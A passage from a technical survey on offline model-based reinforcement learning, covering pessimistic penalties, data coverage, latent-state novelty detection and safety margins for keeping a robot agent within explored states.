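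In 2020, MOReL had the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset, against 5 for the next best method. That ranking is out of date, since MOReL averaged 64 on D4RL, a public set of recordings scored so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100, while recent methods average about 80 on a revised version. Two other results from the paper are still useful. During training, the return in the pessimistic process never substantially exceeded the real return, as the theorem predicts. The real return also depended heavily on the quality of the recordings. On a simulated four-legged robot, MOReL's return was 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy but only 1,001 with the same amount of data from a random one.

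### Graded penalties

MOReL penalizes a pair just above the detector's threshold as much as one far above it. The alternative is a penalty that grows with the uncertainty.

In the one-decision problem, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract √(log(2A/δ)/(2n)) from each action's average reward, where A is the number of actions, n is the number of times that action was tried and δ is the permitted probability of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action's true average reward is at least the resulting lower confidence bound. For 11 actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 1.74 after one try and 0.055 after 1,000. The action that gave a reward of 1 on its only try now scores −0.74 and the reliable one scores 0.445, so the planner correctly chooses the reliable one.

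For tasks with many steps, lower-confidence-bound value iteration subtracts a penalty of this kind from every state-action pair while it works out the values. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse a general version for episodes of H steps. Their penalty Γ_h(s, a) must, with high probability, be at least as large as the error in the estimated value of each pair at step h. The loss compared with the best policy is then at most

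2 · Σ_h E[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

where the expectation follows the best policy through the real world. The proof splits the loss into errors along the chosen policy's path and errors along the best policy's path. The chosen policy depends on the same data as the estimates, so without a penalty it tends to go where chance has made the estimates too high. The penalty removes this first source of loss, because no estimate is then too high. Only undervaluing the best policy still costs anything. Undervaluing a bad route does no harm, since the planner should avoid it anyway.

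MOPO applies the idea to a learned world model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u(s, a) is an upper bound on the model's error at that pair. If u bounds the total variation distance and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the theory sets λ to γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99. A possible error of 0.01 then costs 0.99, almost the largest reward available in one step. With this λ, the penalised return is never higher than the real one.

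In practice, nobody has such a bound. MOPO's experiments replace u with the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and the user picks λ. The researchers say this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls disagreement between the networks the typical measure in such methods.

A graded penalty lets the agent pass through poorly known states if the reward beyond them is large enough. Yu and colleagues regard this as an advantage over MOReL, because the agent can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. They tested their method, MOPO, on recordings of a simulated two-legged "cheetah" running, but changed the reward to favour jumping as well. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO averaged 4,017 by reaching states absent from the recordings. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World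 Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the same kind of penalty to real robots, also to allow cautious exploration beyond the recorded behaviour.

For a confined agent, the jumping result is a failure. The proof covers only the explored region, and the penalised planner left that region because leaving gave a higher reward. The high score shows that the model generalised well here, but nobody could have known that from the recordings alone.

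### Data on one good policy's path

Pessimism also changes how much of the world the recordings must cover. Let d(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that a policy spends at a pair, and μ(s, a) the share of the dataset at that pair. Rashidinejad and colleagues define the policy's concentrability coefficient C as the smallest number for which

d(s, a) ≤ C · μ(s, a)

at every pair. Single-policy coverage means that C is finite for one good policy, usually the best. For example, if the best policy turns left at a certain corner in 2% of its steps and the recordings contain that turn in 0.5% of theirs, C is at least 4. If they never contain the turn, C is infinite.

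Older theory usually required C to be finite for every policy, so the recordings had to include the actions of terrible policies too, such as steering into traffic. Without that data, a planner that isn't pessimistic might overrate actions it has rarely seen. A pessimistic planner rates those actions low, so the recordings need to cover only one policy that is good enough for the job.

If the best policy goes through an unexplored courtyard, the planner has to choose a different one. In the one-decision problem, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the lower-confidence-bound method performs comparably to any action the data cover well, whether or not that action is the best. This is the benefit of pessimism, but *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that the resulting policy also avoids poorly covered regions whose true value might be high.

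With a valid penalty, the planned return is a lower bound on the real return even when the data cover no good policy. Coverage still affects how good the plan is, and in that case the plan is likely to be useless.

Covering a single policy can still take a lot of data. For S states and N recorded transitions, the worst-case error bound for lower-confidence-bound value iteration grows as √(S · C/((1 − γ)⁵ · N)), leaving out constants and logarithms. With 100 states, C = 4 and γ = 0.99, returns range from 0 to 100, and reducing this expression to 1 takes 4 × 10¹² transitions. When the recordings come almost entirely from the best policy, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/N.

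Pessimism isn't always the best way to use good data. In the one-decision problem, if the best action makes up more than half of the data, copying the most common action gives an error that shrinks exponentially with N. The lower-confidence-bound method can't match this rate without losing its guarantee on less favourable data.

### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimism, besides protecting the return, can keep an agent safe when the reward is wrong. They took recordings of a simulated one-legged hopper that should move forward without falling, and replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with the sign reversed. Policies trained on these false rewards often moved better than the policy that made the recordings. They also stayed upright longer, although none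 of the false rewards favoured staying upright. The researchers got similar results with five offline algorithms on dozens of datasets.

The explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. People usually stop recording when a robot falls or a trial fails, so long recordings are mostly successful ones. A pessimistic planner treats whatever would follow a cut-off recording as bad, so it favours behaviour that stays within the recordings for a long time, which here means not falling.

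The mechanism is easy to see in a grid world where the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Every recording that touched the lava ends there. Pessimistic value iteration found the key under all three false rewards. A policy that copied the recorded actions failed, because an action can be common in the data and still lead towards a place where the data stop.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the given reward, whether or not that reward is correct, while staying within the support of the data. The support is everything that has some chance of appearing in the data. MOReL, MOPO and lower-confidence-bound value iteration all have this property. If the support contains only safe states, the policy will mostly stay safe without any safety labels. This suggests that engineers could confine an agent partly by choosing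 what to record, and that more varied data can hurt when the reward is wrong, because the policy has more behaviours to choose from.

The guarantee holds only if the data cover everything the best policy does and the algorithm is pessimistic enough. Being in the data's support is a much weaker condition than being known, because the support includes even a state-action pair that appears once in a million recordings. The bias toward long recordings also works against the user if recordings stop at successes and continue through failures.

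The guarantee also discounts time. Li and colleagues bound the quantity

(1 − γ) · Σ_t γᵗ · P(the agent has left the support by step t).

This sum equals E[γᵀ], where T is now the step at which the learned policy first leaves the support. If the sum is 0.001 and γ is 0.99, the chance of leaving within 100 steps is at most about 0.3%. For 1,000 steps, the same calculation gives a number above 1, so it places no limit on the chance of leaving.

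### When a perfect model makes the agent worse

If penalties work by steering the planner away from the model's errors, a perfect model should need no penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator. This reduced all penalties based on model uncertainty to zero, and performance collapsed. The score of MOBILE, the leading method in their comparison, fell from 106.6 to 17.2 on one hopper dataset and from 87.7 to 7.2 on one walker dataset. Its average over nine datasets fell from 97 to 39.

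The cause is a shortcut that the theory leaves out. Errors build up in long simulated runs, so practical methods start from a recorded state and simulate only a few steps. They estimate a state's value as the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Some states can appear only at the last step of such a run. These methods use the values of those states to update other states but never update the values themselves, since no run continues from there. These edge-of-reach states can therefore keep values that are far too high, which inflate the values of earlier states and lead the policy towards the edge-of-reach states.

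In a small test problem, Sims and colleagues corrected the values only at edge-of-reach states. These made up just 0.4% of the states visited in training, and correcting them solved the problem completely. Their general remedy, RAVL, trains several value estimates and uses the lowest. The estimates differ most where training has never updated them, so using the lowest is most pessimistic there. RAVL averaged 94 on the nine datasets with the learned model and 96 with the true one.

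The usual penalties seem to have worked largely by accident, because model uncertainty also tends to be high far from the recorded states. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a penalty can find a model's errors, as a confined agent needs it to. The models in these benchmarks are also unusually accurate, and Sims and colleagues expect that tasks with larger model errors may need both kinds of pessimism. Planning over a full table, as in E3, avoids the edge-of-reach problem because value iteration updates every state.

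### Hard cuts and selective penalties in 2026

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the hard cut with the graded penalty. Its method, MC-ETM, trains a model that gives each possible transition an energy, a score that is low for plausible transitions. It creates the implausible examples needed for training by slightly changing the latent code of a real next state, so the model learns to reject transitions that are almost right. MC-ETM ends a simulated run when the energy exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, it subtracts a penalty based on how far the value estimates differ across an ensemble.

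MC-ETM averaged 80.8 on 12 D4RL datasets, a small gain over MOBILE's 80.0. The tests with parts removed are more informative. On three medium-quality datasets, the full method averaged 92, compared with 86 without the cut and 63 without the penalty. The cut alone leaves too many errors inside the boundary. In one test on a mix of ordinary and artificially disturbed transitions, energy and prediction error had a correlation of 0.79, so energy is a useful signal of prediction error but far from a guarantee.

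An engineer who uses MC-ETM for confinement but can't test in the real environment may not know which energy threshold to choose. The researchers tuned it separately for each dataset, with values from −10 to 5. MC-ETM also sets a run's future reward to zero when it cuts the run off, rather than to a large negative value. If real rewards can be negative, the planner may therefore choose actions that get the run cut off over actions that let it continue. E3 has the same problem with negative payoffs.

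*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the penalty for some unfamiliar actions. Its method, DOSER, uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. DOSER adds noise to an action, uses the model to remove it, and treats a large difference between the result and the original as a sign that the action is unfamiliar. It then predicts the state that the unfamiliar action would lead to. If that state looks familiar and its value is at least as high as that of the state the best familiar action would lead to, the action gets a bonus. Otherwise it gets a penalty.

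DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine D4RL datasets, against 93.0 for the best earlier method in the comparison. A version that penalised all unfamiliar actions equally averaged 91.6, so uniform pessimism lowered the average by less than two points on these tasks. MC-ETM, with its hard cut, averaged 97.5 on the same nine datasets.

The bonus is hard to reconcile with a safety proof because it depends on the predicted outcome of an action that the detector has just marked as unfamiliar, and predictions are least reliable for such actions. The predicted next state may look familiar but be wrong, as with the simulated car that jumped out of the forbidden rectangle. Wang and colleagues list DOSER's dependence on the learned model's accuracy among its limitations.

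### What a finite penalty leaves open

All of these methods compare policies by average return, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. In the earlier example, with γ = 0.99, one policy earns 0.5 per step and never leaves the known states, for a return of 50. The other earns 0.9 per step but has a 20% chance of leaving, which we now place right at the start. With a HALT penalty of 1 per step, its planned return is about 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 100 = 52, so the planner still chooses it.

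A HALT penalty above 1.1 reverses this choice, but preventing rarer exits takes a much larger penalty. If the second policy leaves with a probability of one in a million, the planner rejects it only when the penalty reaches about 400,000 per step. At that penalty, an error of one in a million in an estimated probability shifts the planned return by 40, so the model would have to be extremely accurate. One can instead state the requirement directly as a limit on the failure probability p, but this needs equally accurate estimates.

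Because of discounting, late exits lower a policy's planned return by almost nothing. Suppose the second policy is certain to leave the known states at step 500. With a HALT penalty of 1, its planned return is still about 89, and the planner chooses it over the policy that never leaves. This is reasonable if the aim is to collect discounted reward. But safety rules usually apply equally at every step, since hitting a pedestrian at step 500 is as bad as hitting one at step 1.

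Even a good lower bound on the average return allows rare disasters. A policy that returns 90 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and −100 in the remaining one still averages 89.8.

Finally, HALT exists only in the plan. If a gust of wind pushes the real robot through the gate, or the detector has wrongly labelled the gate as known, the robot does not halt. Its policy network still produces an action for whatever the camera shows, even if it was never trained on anything beyond the gate. Pessimism makes the robot less likely to enter, but preventing entry requires checking each action while the robot is running.

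## What "known" means when the states are learned

E3 can count visits because the agent always observes its state. A delivery robot can count only how often its encoder has produced each latent state, and this count is useful only if situations that share a latent state also behave alike.

### Counting visits to decoded states

The favourable case is the Block Markov decision process, in which each observation can come from only one hidden state. A perfect decoder therefore exists that maps every image to the state that produced it. With this decoder, the robot can count its visits to each decoded state in a table, as E3 does. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that the usual guarantees for tabular methods then apply, with the number of hidden states replacing the far larger number of possible images.

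The robot has to learn the decoder without ever seeing a hidden state. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that learns it one time step at a time, as HOMER does. The algorithm trains a function to predict the robot's previous state and action from the current image. The best prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each previous state-action pair, and this list is the same for all images that come from one hidden state. The algorithm groups images with similar lists, treats each group as a state, and estimates the transition probabilities by counting moves between groups.

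Under the theorem's assumptions, the learned decoder recognises every state with probability at least 1 − ε_f, and the estimated transition probabilities are close to the true ones. The safety bound p + Tη then needs a further term for misread images. Over T steps, the probability of at least one misreading is at most Tε_f, so the bound becomes

p + T(η + ε_f).

In the earlier example, p = 0.001, T = 100 and η = 0.00001 gave a bound of 0.002. A decoder that misreads one image in 1,000 adds 0.1 to that bound. To add no more than 0.001, it must misread at most one image in 100,000.

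The theorem also requires that hidden states differ in how the agent gets to them. Suppose that turning a certain corner leads to a wet street 95% of the time and an icy one 5% of the time, and that nothing else leads to either. Both streets then have the same list of earlier state-action pairs, which contains only this turn. The algorithm would put them in one group, even if the camera showed the ice clearly. This can't happen if each state-action pair always leads to the same state.

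Du and colleagues tested the algorithm on combination locks with three states per level and four actions. The algorithm received only noisy observations but did far better than ordinary Q-learning, even though they gave Q-learning the hidden states. Q-learning could not solve locks with 15 or more levels within 100,000 episodes.

### Counting with features instead of a table

Most encoders produce a list of numbers rather than one of a few groups, and the robot rarely gets the same list twice. One substitute for the visit count describes each state-action pair by a feature vector x. Let Σ be the sum of the outer products xxᵀ over all past pairs, plus λ times the identity matrix, where λ is a small positive number that keeps Σ invertible. A pair is known if

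xᵀΣ⁻¹x ≤ β

for a chosen threshold β. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, use a test of this kind to give the agent a bonus for exploring rarely visited pairs. A confined agent would treat the same pairs as exits.

If every pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, the expression is 1/(n + λ), where n is the number of times the pair has been tried. With λ = 1 and β = 0.05, a pair is known after 19 tries. The feature test is therefore a visit count in which tries of similar pairs can also count towards a pair.

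Suppose a robot's actions have two features, forward speed and sharpness of turn. The data contain 99 drives straight ahead, with x = (1, 0), and 3 turns on the spot, with x = (0, 1). With λ = 1, Σ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so xᵀΣ⁻¹x = x₁²/100 + x₂²/4.

| Action | x | xᵀΣ⁻¹x | Known at β = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | (1, 0) | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gentle bend | (1, 0.2) | 0.02 | Yes |
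| Sharper bend | (1, 0.5) | 0.0725 | No |
| Turn on the spot | (0, 1) | 0.25 | No |

The gentle bend counts as known although the robot never tried it. This is justified if the outcome is a linear function of the features plus random noise. The variance of a prediction at x is then at most xᵀΣ⁻¹x times the variance of the noise, and λ adds a small bias. For the gentle bend, the prediction's standard deviation is at most 0.14 times that of the noise. But if the wheels start to slip in any bend sharper than 0.1, the outcome is no longer linear, and the test does not detect this.

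Agarwal and colleagues also bound the loss when an encoder merges states that behave differently. The bound depends on the average disagreement between merged states along the best policy's path, divided by (1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, this multiplies the disagreement by a million. Bad merges among states that the best policy avoids do not increase the bound.

### When a new situation gets a familiar latent state

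The decoded count and the feature test both use the encoder's output without checking it. If the encoder maps a new situation onto a familiar latent state, the count is high and the verifier applies its proof to the wrong state.

For example, suppose the robot has braked 300,000 times in the latent state "wet street" without skidding. By the rule of three, this supports η = 0.00001 at 95% confidence. After the first frost, the encoder maps black ice to the same latent state, and on ice the robot skids one time in five. The count is still 300,000, but if the robot brakes ten times on ice, the chance of at least one skid is 89%.

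Training can produce such an encoder. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) uses "feature collapse" to mean that a network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same place. The paper studies networks that feed a Gaussian process, a model that is confident near its training examples. After a collapse, the Gaussian process is as confident about the unfamiliar inputs as about the familiar ones. The usual training objective directly encourages this collapse.

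In *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), Yang, Kar and colleagues prove a related result for classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as X-rays. The features that distinguish X-rays from other pictures do not help tell diseases apart, so a network that compresses its input as far as the task allows discards them. In their tests, a classifier for medical images was poor at recognising that handwritten digits were not medical images. When one of its two error rates (false alarms and misses) was held at 5%, the other was 53%.

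The theorem assumes complete compression, which real networks may not reach. A world model's encoder may also keep more information than a classifier's, because the model has to predict what happens next. But if all the recordings come from summer, training doesn't reward the encoder for representing ice.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose first checking each image with a separate network that other researchers trained on varied pictures and that is not trained further. On its own, this network had an error rate of 0.9% on images from other domains, but 79.7% on new classes within the same domain. They therefore use it alongside the classifier's features.

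### Fibers

The fiber of a latent state z is the set of all true states that the encoder maps to z. In the example, wet tarmac and black ice lie on the same fiber. No check whose only input is the latent state can tell them apart, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Let x and x′ be two true states with E(x) = E(x′) = z, where E is the encoder, and let c be any check on the latent state.
2. Then c(E(x)) = c(z) = c(E(x′)), so the check gives the same answer for both, and if one is familiar and the other is not, it is wrong about one of them.

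This applies to visit counts, the feature test, novelty detectors and neural networks of any size, as long as they work from the latent state alone. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions a filter must refuse because different true states share a latent state, and separates two causes of this sharing. If two true states produce the same image, every encoder maps them to the same latent state, and only another sensor can help. If the images differ but the encoder drops the difference, a second encoder can recover it.

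A check that also uses past latents can do better, because two states with the same latent now may lead to different latents later. The history doesn't help if the latents never diverge. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) show this in *Latent Safety Filters* with a cart that balances a pole on a track extending two metres either side of the centre. Their encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but drops the cart's position and speed. They started two runs with the pole at the same angle, one with the cart at rest in the centre and the other with it 1.5 metres from the centre and moving outwards. The latent histories were identical, but one cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

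Comparing the model's predictions with the encoder's next output doesn't help here either. The pole's motion depends on the pole and the motor force but not on the cart's position, so a model of the pole alone can predict every latent state perfectly.

### Two margins for a certificate

Even without merged states, a proof about the latent model holds for the real system only with some allowance for error. Such a proof often uses a barrier function φ, which gives each latent state a number that is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. The controller must keep φ from falling faster than the rate αφ, where α is a chosen constant. This limit approaches zero near the edge, so φ never becomes negative.

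This argument uses the latent model's motion. Let e be the largest gap, over all true states in the region, between the real motion of the latent state and the model's prediction. If the slope of φ is at most L, the model's error can make φ fall faster by at most Le. The real rate of change therefore satisfies

dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Le.

When φ falls to −Le/α, the right-hand side is zero, so φ cannot fall further. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* that the real system stays safe if every latent state with φ ≥ −Le/α is safe. With L = 1, e = 0.2 and α = 4, the margin Le/α is 0.05. The margin is proportional to the model's error e, which is hard to establish from data because it is a maximum over the whole region, not an average over the recordings.

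Lutkus and colleagues call a latent state safe only if no unsafe true state maps to it. This deals with fibers correctly, but one unsafe state rules out its entire fiber, and there may be no safe latent states left. Mootz and colleagues replace this yes-or-no condition with a second margin. Let h(x) measure how safe the true state x is, with negative values for violations, and pick a reference state x_z on each fiber. The fiber defect is

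D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over all reachable states x on the fiber of z.

It is the most that true safety can fall below the reference while the latent state stays the same. If φ(z) is never higher than h(x_z), then at every moment

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Le/α + D_max),

where D_max is the largest defect of any reachable fiber. The last expression is negative, so this alone does not keep the system safe. Engineers have to subtract both margins from φ and then check that the lowered function is still a valid barrier.

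Mootz and colleagues illustrate the defect with a system whose latent state is a single number, fixed at 0.5, and whose hidden variable v changes at the rate 0.5 − av. For example, v could be the temperature of a battery, which the camera can't detect, and a could be the strength of the cooling. True safety is h = 0.5 − 0.5v, v starts at 0.8 or less, and the reference state has v = 0. The barrier φ is always 0.5, and the latent model has no error.

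If a is 0.8, v never exceeds 0.8, so the defect is 0.4 and h stays at 0.1 or above. If a is 0.5, v approaches 1 and h approaches zero. If a is 0.25, v approaches 2, the defect is 1 and h falls towards −0.5, a violation that leaves φ unchanged. If a is zero or negative, v can grow without limit, so the defect is infinite and no certificate based on the latent state exists.

Missing information therefore does not always rule out a certificate. A hidden quantity that fades or settles requires a finite margin. One that grows can still allow a certificate if the harm it does is limited. For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that a finite margin exists exactly when safety does not depend on any hidden quantity that grows by itself. Engineers who know the system's equations can check this before they train a controller.

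They also tried to estimate the two margins for learned encoders on the cart and pole. Each encoder compressed four physical quantities into two numbers. They trained 30 plain encoders and 30 that were also trained so that a linear readout could recover the cart's position. Safety was 1 in the centre of the track and 0 at either end.

The latent model's error did not reveal which encoders were better. It averaged 0.96 for the plain encoders and 1.29 for the others. The median estimated fiber defect, by contrast, fell from 0.803 to 0.032, with no overlap between the two groups. Some plain encoders gave almost the same latent state to a cart near the centre and one 1.5 metres away. After subtracting both margins, 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra training objective still had a region where the bound could support safety, compared with none of the 29 plain encoders that the researchers could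 evaluate. (They excluded one whose cart left the track.)

All 59 of these controllers kept the cart on the track, so the experiment compares what a bound can support, not how safely the systems behaved. The estimates come from samples and do not certify anything. The researchers needed the true state of every sample to compute them, and engineers often lack that when they have only camera images. In the excluded system, with the same calibration, one run reached the end of the track while the barrier was still at 0.26.

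### Predictions that return to familiar latents

A verifier or planner also uses latent states that the world model predicts, and these can look familiar even when the encoder works well. Seo and colleagues saw this with a simulated car, which jumped out of the forbidden rectangle in the model's predictions. They warn that any test based only on the predicted latent state will be overconfident, because the model tends to map unfamiliar situations to familiar latents.

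In a version of the task where the training data never entered the forbidden zone, they compared two novelty tests. Each test estimated how common its input was in the training data, and the researchers then used it to compute which states were unsafe. With the latent state alone as input, the result identified 56% of the unsafe states. With the latent state and the action together, it identified 87%. The second test can respond to the unfamiliar action that takes the car over the boundary, before the model has produced a familiar-looking latent for the other side. This is another reason to define known state-action pairs instead of known states. (The paper's safety filter, UNISafe, uses disagreement between networks, also computed from both.)

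In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied longer predictions by recurrent state-space models, the type of world model in Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from images. They trained models five times on each of four simulated tasks, with a million steps per run. Five additional networks predicted the next latent state, and their disagreement measured how unfamiliar a transition was.

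From each trained model, the researchers took the ten starting states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most. They ran the model forward 50 steps from each state, ten times, then carried out the same actions in the true simulator and compared the body's positions. From familiar starts, position error grew while disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but soon fell to the same low level, although position error kept growing.

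Plots of the predicted runs suggest an explanation. Runs from unfamiliar starts drifted towards the parts of the latent space that the training data covered well, where the networks agree. Berger and colleagues call this an attractor. In a comparison model that worked directly with physical quantities such as joint angles, predictions instead became unstable and disagreement stayed high. The latent models also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions, in 1,000 runs per trained model. A planner that searches for high rewards may therefore favour runs that the model wrongly predicts will return to familiar states.

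The evidence for the attractor is weaker than that for the falling disagreement. It comes from two-dimensional projections of the latent space, and the researchers present it as an observation, not a definitive finding. They also chose the unfamiliar starting states because the networks disagreed strongly about them, so the experiment does not cover unfamiliar states on which the networks agreed from the outset.

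The failure probability p depends on how the verifier treats a run that leaves the explored region and then seems to return. E3's absorbing state handles this correctly if a check flags the exit when it happens, because the run then counts as a failure whatever the model predicts afterwards. The experiments give some support for such a check, since disagreement was high at the unfamiliar starts. But if the check misses the exit, later steps are unlikely to reveal it, and averaging the disagreement over all 50 steps may dilute the only signal of the exit.

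## How unfamiliar states are scored and where the alarm is set

A novelty detector computes a score for a state, an action or a transition and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score determines which kinds of novelty the detector can respond to, and the threshold sets the balance between false alarms and misses.

### Novel states, novel actions and changed consequences

A delivery robot may enter an unfamiliar state, such as a courtyard that appears in none of its recordings. It may also be about to take an unusual action in a familiar state, such as reversing at speed down a street where it has only driven forwards. Or the state and the action may both be familiar but their consequences may have changed, as when black ice that the camera can't detect covers the usual street.

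Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, similarly distinguish states that the agent met too rarely in training from environments whose transition probabilities have changed since training. Sensor faults are a third category. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, separate sensory anomalies, which distort the observations but not the environment, from semantic anomalies, such as a change in wind or gravity.

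No detector can recognise hidden ice before the robot's first action on it. Until then, the latent states and the proposed action are the same with or without the ice, so the score is the same too. The first input that differs is the next state, which arrives after the robot has braked.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulate a car that moves 1.5 times as fast as usual inside a slippery zone. Its world model learned from 1,500 runs without the zone. Disagreement among an ensemble of networks was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The gap between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder produced from the next image rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. This left time to steer away because the obstacle was further on, but the warning would come too late if the first badly predicted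 step were itself the accident.

### Six scores

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) collects the common scores in one test framework. In the table, x is the state, state-action pair or whole transition that the engineers choose to score. Its mean and covariance in the training data are μ and Σ, and its estimated probability density is p̂. The function f compresses x, and g reconstructs it. Network m of M predicts the next state ŝ_m, the average prediction is s̄, and the actual next state is s′.

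| Score | Formula | Responds to | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | (x − μ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(x − μ) | Distance from the mean, relative to the data's spread | Gaps inside the data |
| Density | −log p̂(x) | Inputs with few close neighbours in the data | Gaps that the estimate smooths over |
| Reconstruction error | ‖x − g(f(x))‖² | Patterns absent from training | New inputs that the network reconstructs well anyway |
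| Ensemble disagreement | (1/M) Σ_m ‖ŝ_m − s̄‖² | Pairs for which the data leave the prediction open | Errors that all networks share |
| One-step prediction error | ‖s′ − ŝ‖² | Outcomes that the model did not predict | Everything before the action |
| Cumulative sum (CUSUM) | g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k) | Small shifts that persist | Brief anomalies |

The Mahalanobis distance works well if the data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. Suppose the robot drives equally often along two parallel streets 100 metres apart. The mean position lies halfway between them, and the standard deviation across the streets is 50 metres. An unexplored courtyard at the midpoint scores 0, the lowest possible value, while the streets score 1. The distance also depends on the spread of the data but not the amount. Ten recordings and ten million can give the same Σ, so a low score does not mean that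 a state is known in E3's sense.

A density estimate can identify the courtyard as unfamiliar. Kernel density estimation places a small bump of width h on every recorded point and averages the bumps. If h is a few metres, the estimated density p̂ is close to zero between the streets. If h is 100 metres, the bumps cover the courtyard and it looks familiar, while at one centimetre almost every new position on the street looks novel. In many dimensions, even familiar inputs have few close neighbours, so no width works well.

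One-step prediction error needs a rule for random outcomes. Mittag and colleagues include a detector that samples several next states from each network and scores only the distance from the observed next state to the nearest sample. A random outcome then raises no alarm as long as some network occasionally predicts it. However, the detector can miss a change in how often an outcome occurs. Suppose the wheels slip in 1% of brakings on wet leaves, but in 20% after a frost. The networks already predict an occasional slip, so each slip can look normal.

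The cumulative sum can pick up this change. e_t is the monitored quantity, ν is its usual average and k is a small allowance that keeps chance variation from building up. Suppose e_t is 1 for a slip and 0 otherwise, ν is 0.01, k is 0.05 and the alarm threshold is 2. Before the frost, the sum tends to fall by 0.05 per braking and stays near zero. After the frost, it gains 0.14 per braking on average, so the alarm comes after about 15 brakings and three slips. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but allows more slips before the alarm.

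Aljaafari and colleagues look for drift in a window of the last ten observations. For each sensor value, they compute its average over the window and how close the latest reading is to the others. The average responds to a change in level, and the closeness responds to a change in shape, such as a new oscillation. Their detector does not use the agent's actions, so if the effects of those actions change, it can respond only once the pattern of observations changes too.

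### Too little data or too much noise

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as more data arrive. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as whether a pedestrian steps left or right, and no amount of data removes it.

Confinement needs a score for epistemic uncertainty. A pair with a random outcome can still be known, because the failure probability p already accounts for the randomness. Prashant and colleagues also count states with highly random outcomes as novel, so a confined agent that used their definition would have to avoid some states that its model describes correctly.

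Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, separate the two kinds with entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For K networks with predicted distributions P₁ to P_K, their score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions:

u = H((1/K) Σ_k P_k) − (1/K) Σ_k H(P_k).

Suppose two networks both give the pedestrian a 50% chance of stepping left. The average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of one bit, and each separate prediction also has an entropy of one bit, so the difference, u, is 0. Now suppose one network gives a 100% chance of left and the other a 100% chance of right. The average is still 50%, with one bit of entropy, but each separate prediction has none, so u is one bit, and more data would help only in this second case.

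Latent states are usually lists of continuous numbers, and each network predicts a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over them. The ordinary entropy of an average of Gaussians has no exact formula. Shyam and colleagues therefore replace it with the quadratic Rényi entropy, H₂(P) = −log ∫ p(x)² dx, which does have one. The resulting score is the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which Seo and colleagues use for latent world models. For two networks whose predictions have the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, in one dimension, it simplifies to

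−log((1 + exp(−d²/(4σ²)))/2).

If the networks disagree by 1 cm about a position with 10 cm of noise, the score is about 0.001. With 1 mm of noise, the same disagreement scores 0.69. The variance between the average predictions would be the same in both cases. In a simulated task where a robot arm pulls a block out of a stack, a safety filter based on that variance left 28% of runs unfinished, compared with 8% for a filter based on the divergence. Their failure rates were similar (18% and 20%, respectively).

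Dividing by σ² can also inflate the score. In a nearly deterministic world, the networks learn tiny values of σ, so even a harmless disagreement gets a high score. Shyam and colleagues reduce this effect by moving every predicted variance most of the way towards a fixed upper limit. The score also levels off, at log 2 (about 0.69) for two networks, so it does not distinguish large disagreements from enormous ones. It isolates the lack of data only to the extent that the networks have learned the noise correctly and disagree where data are missing.

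### Calibrating the threshold

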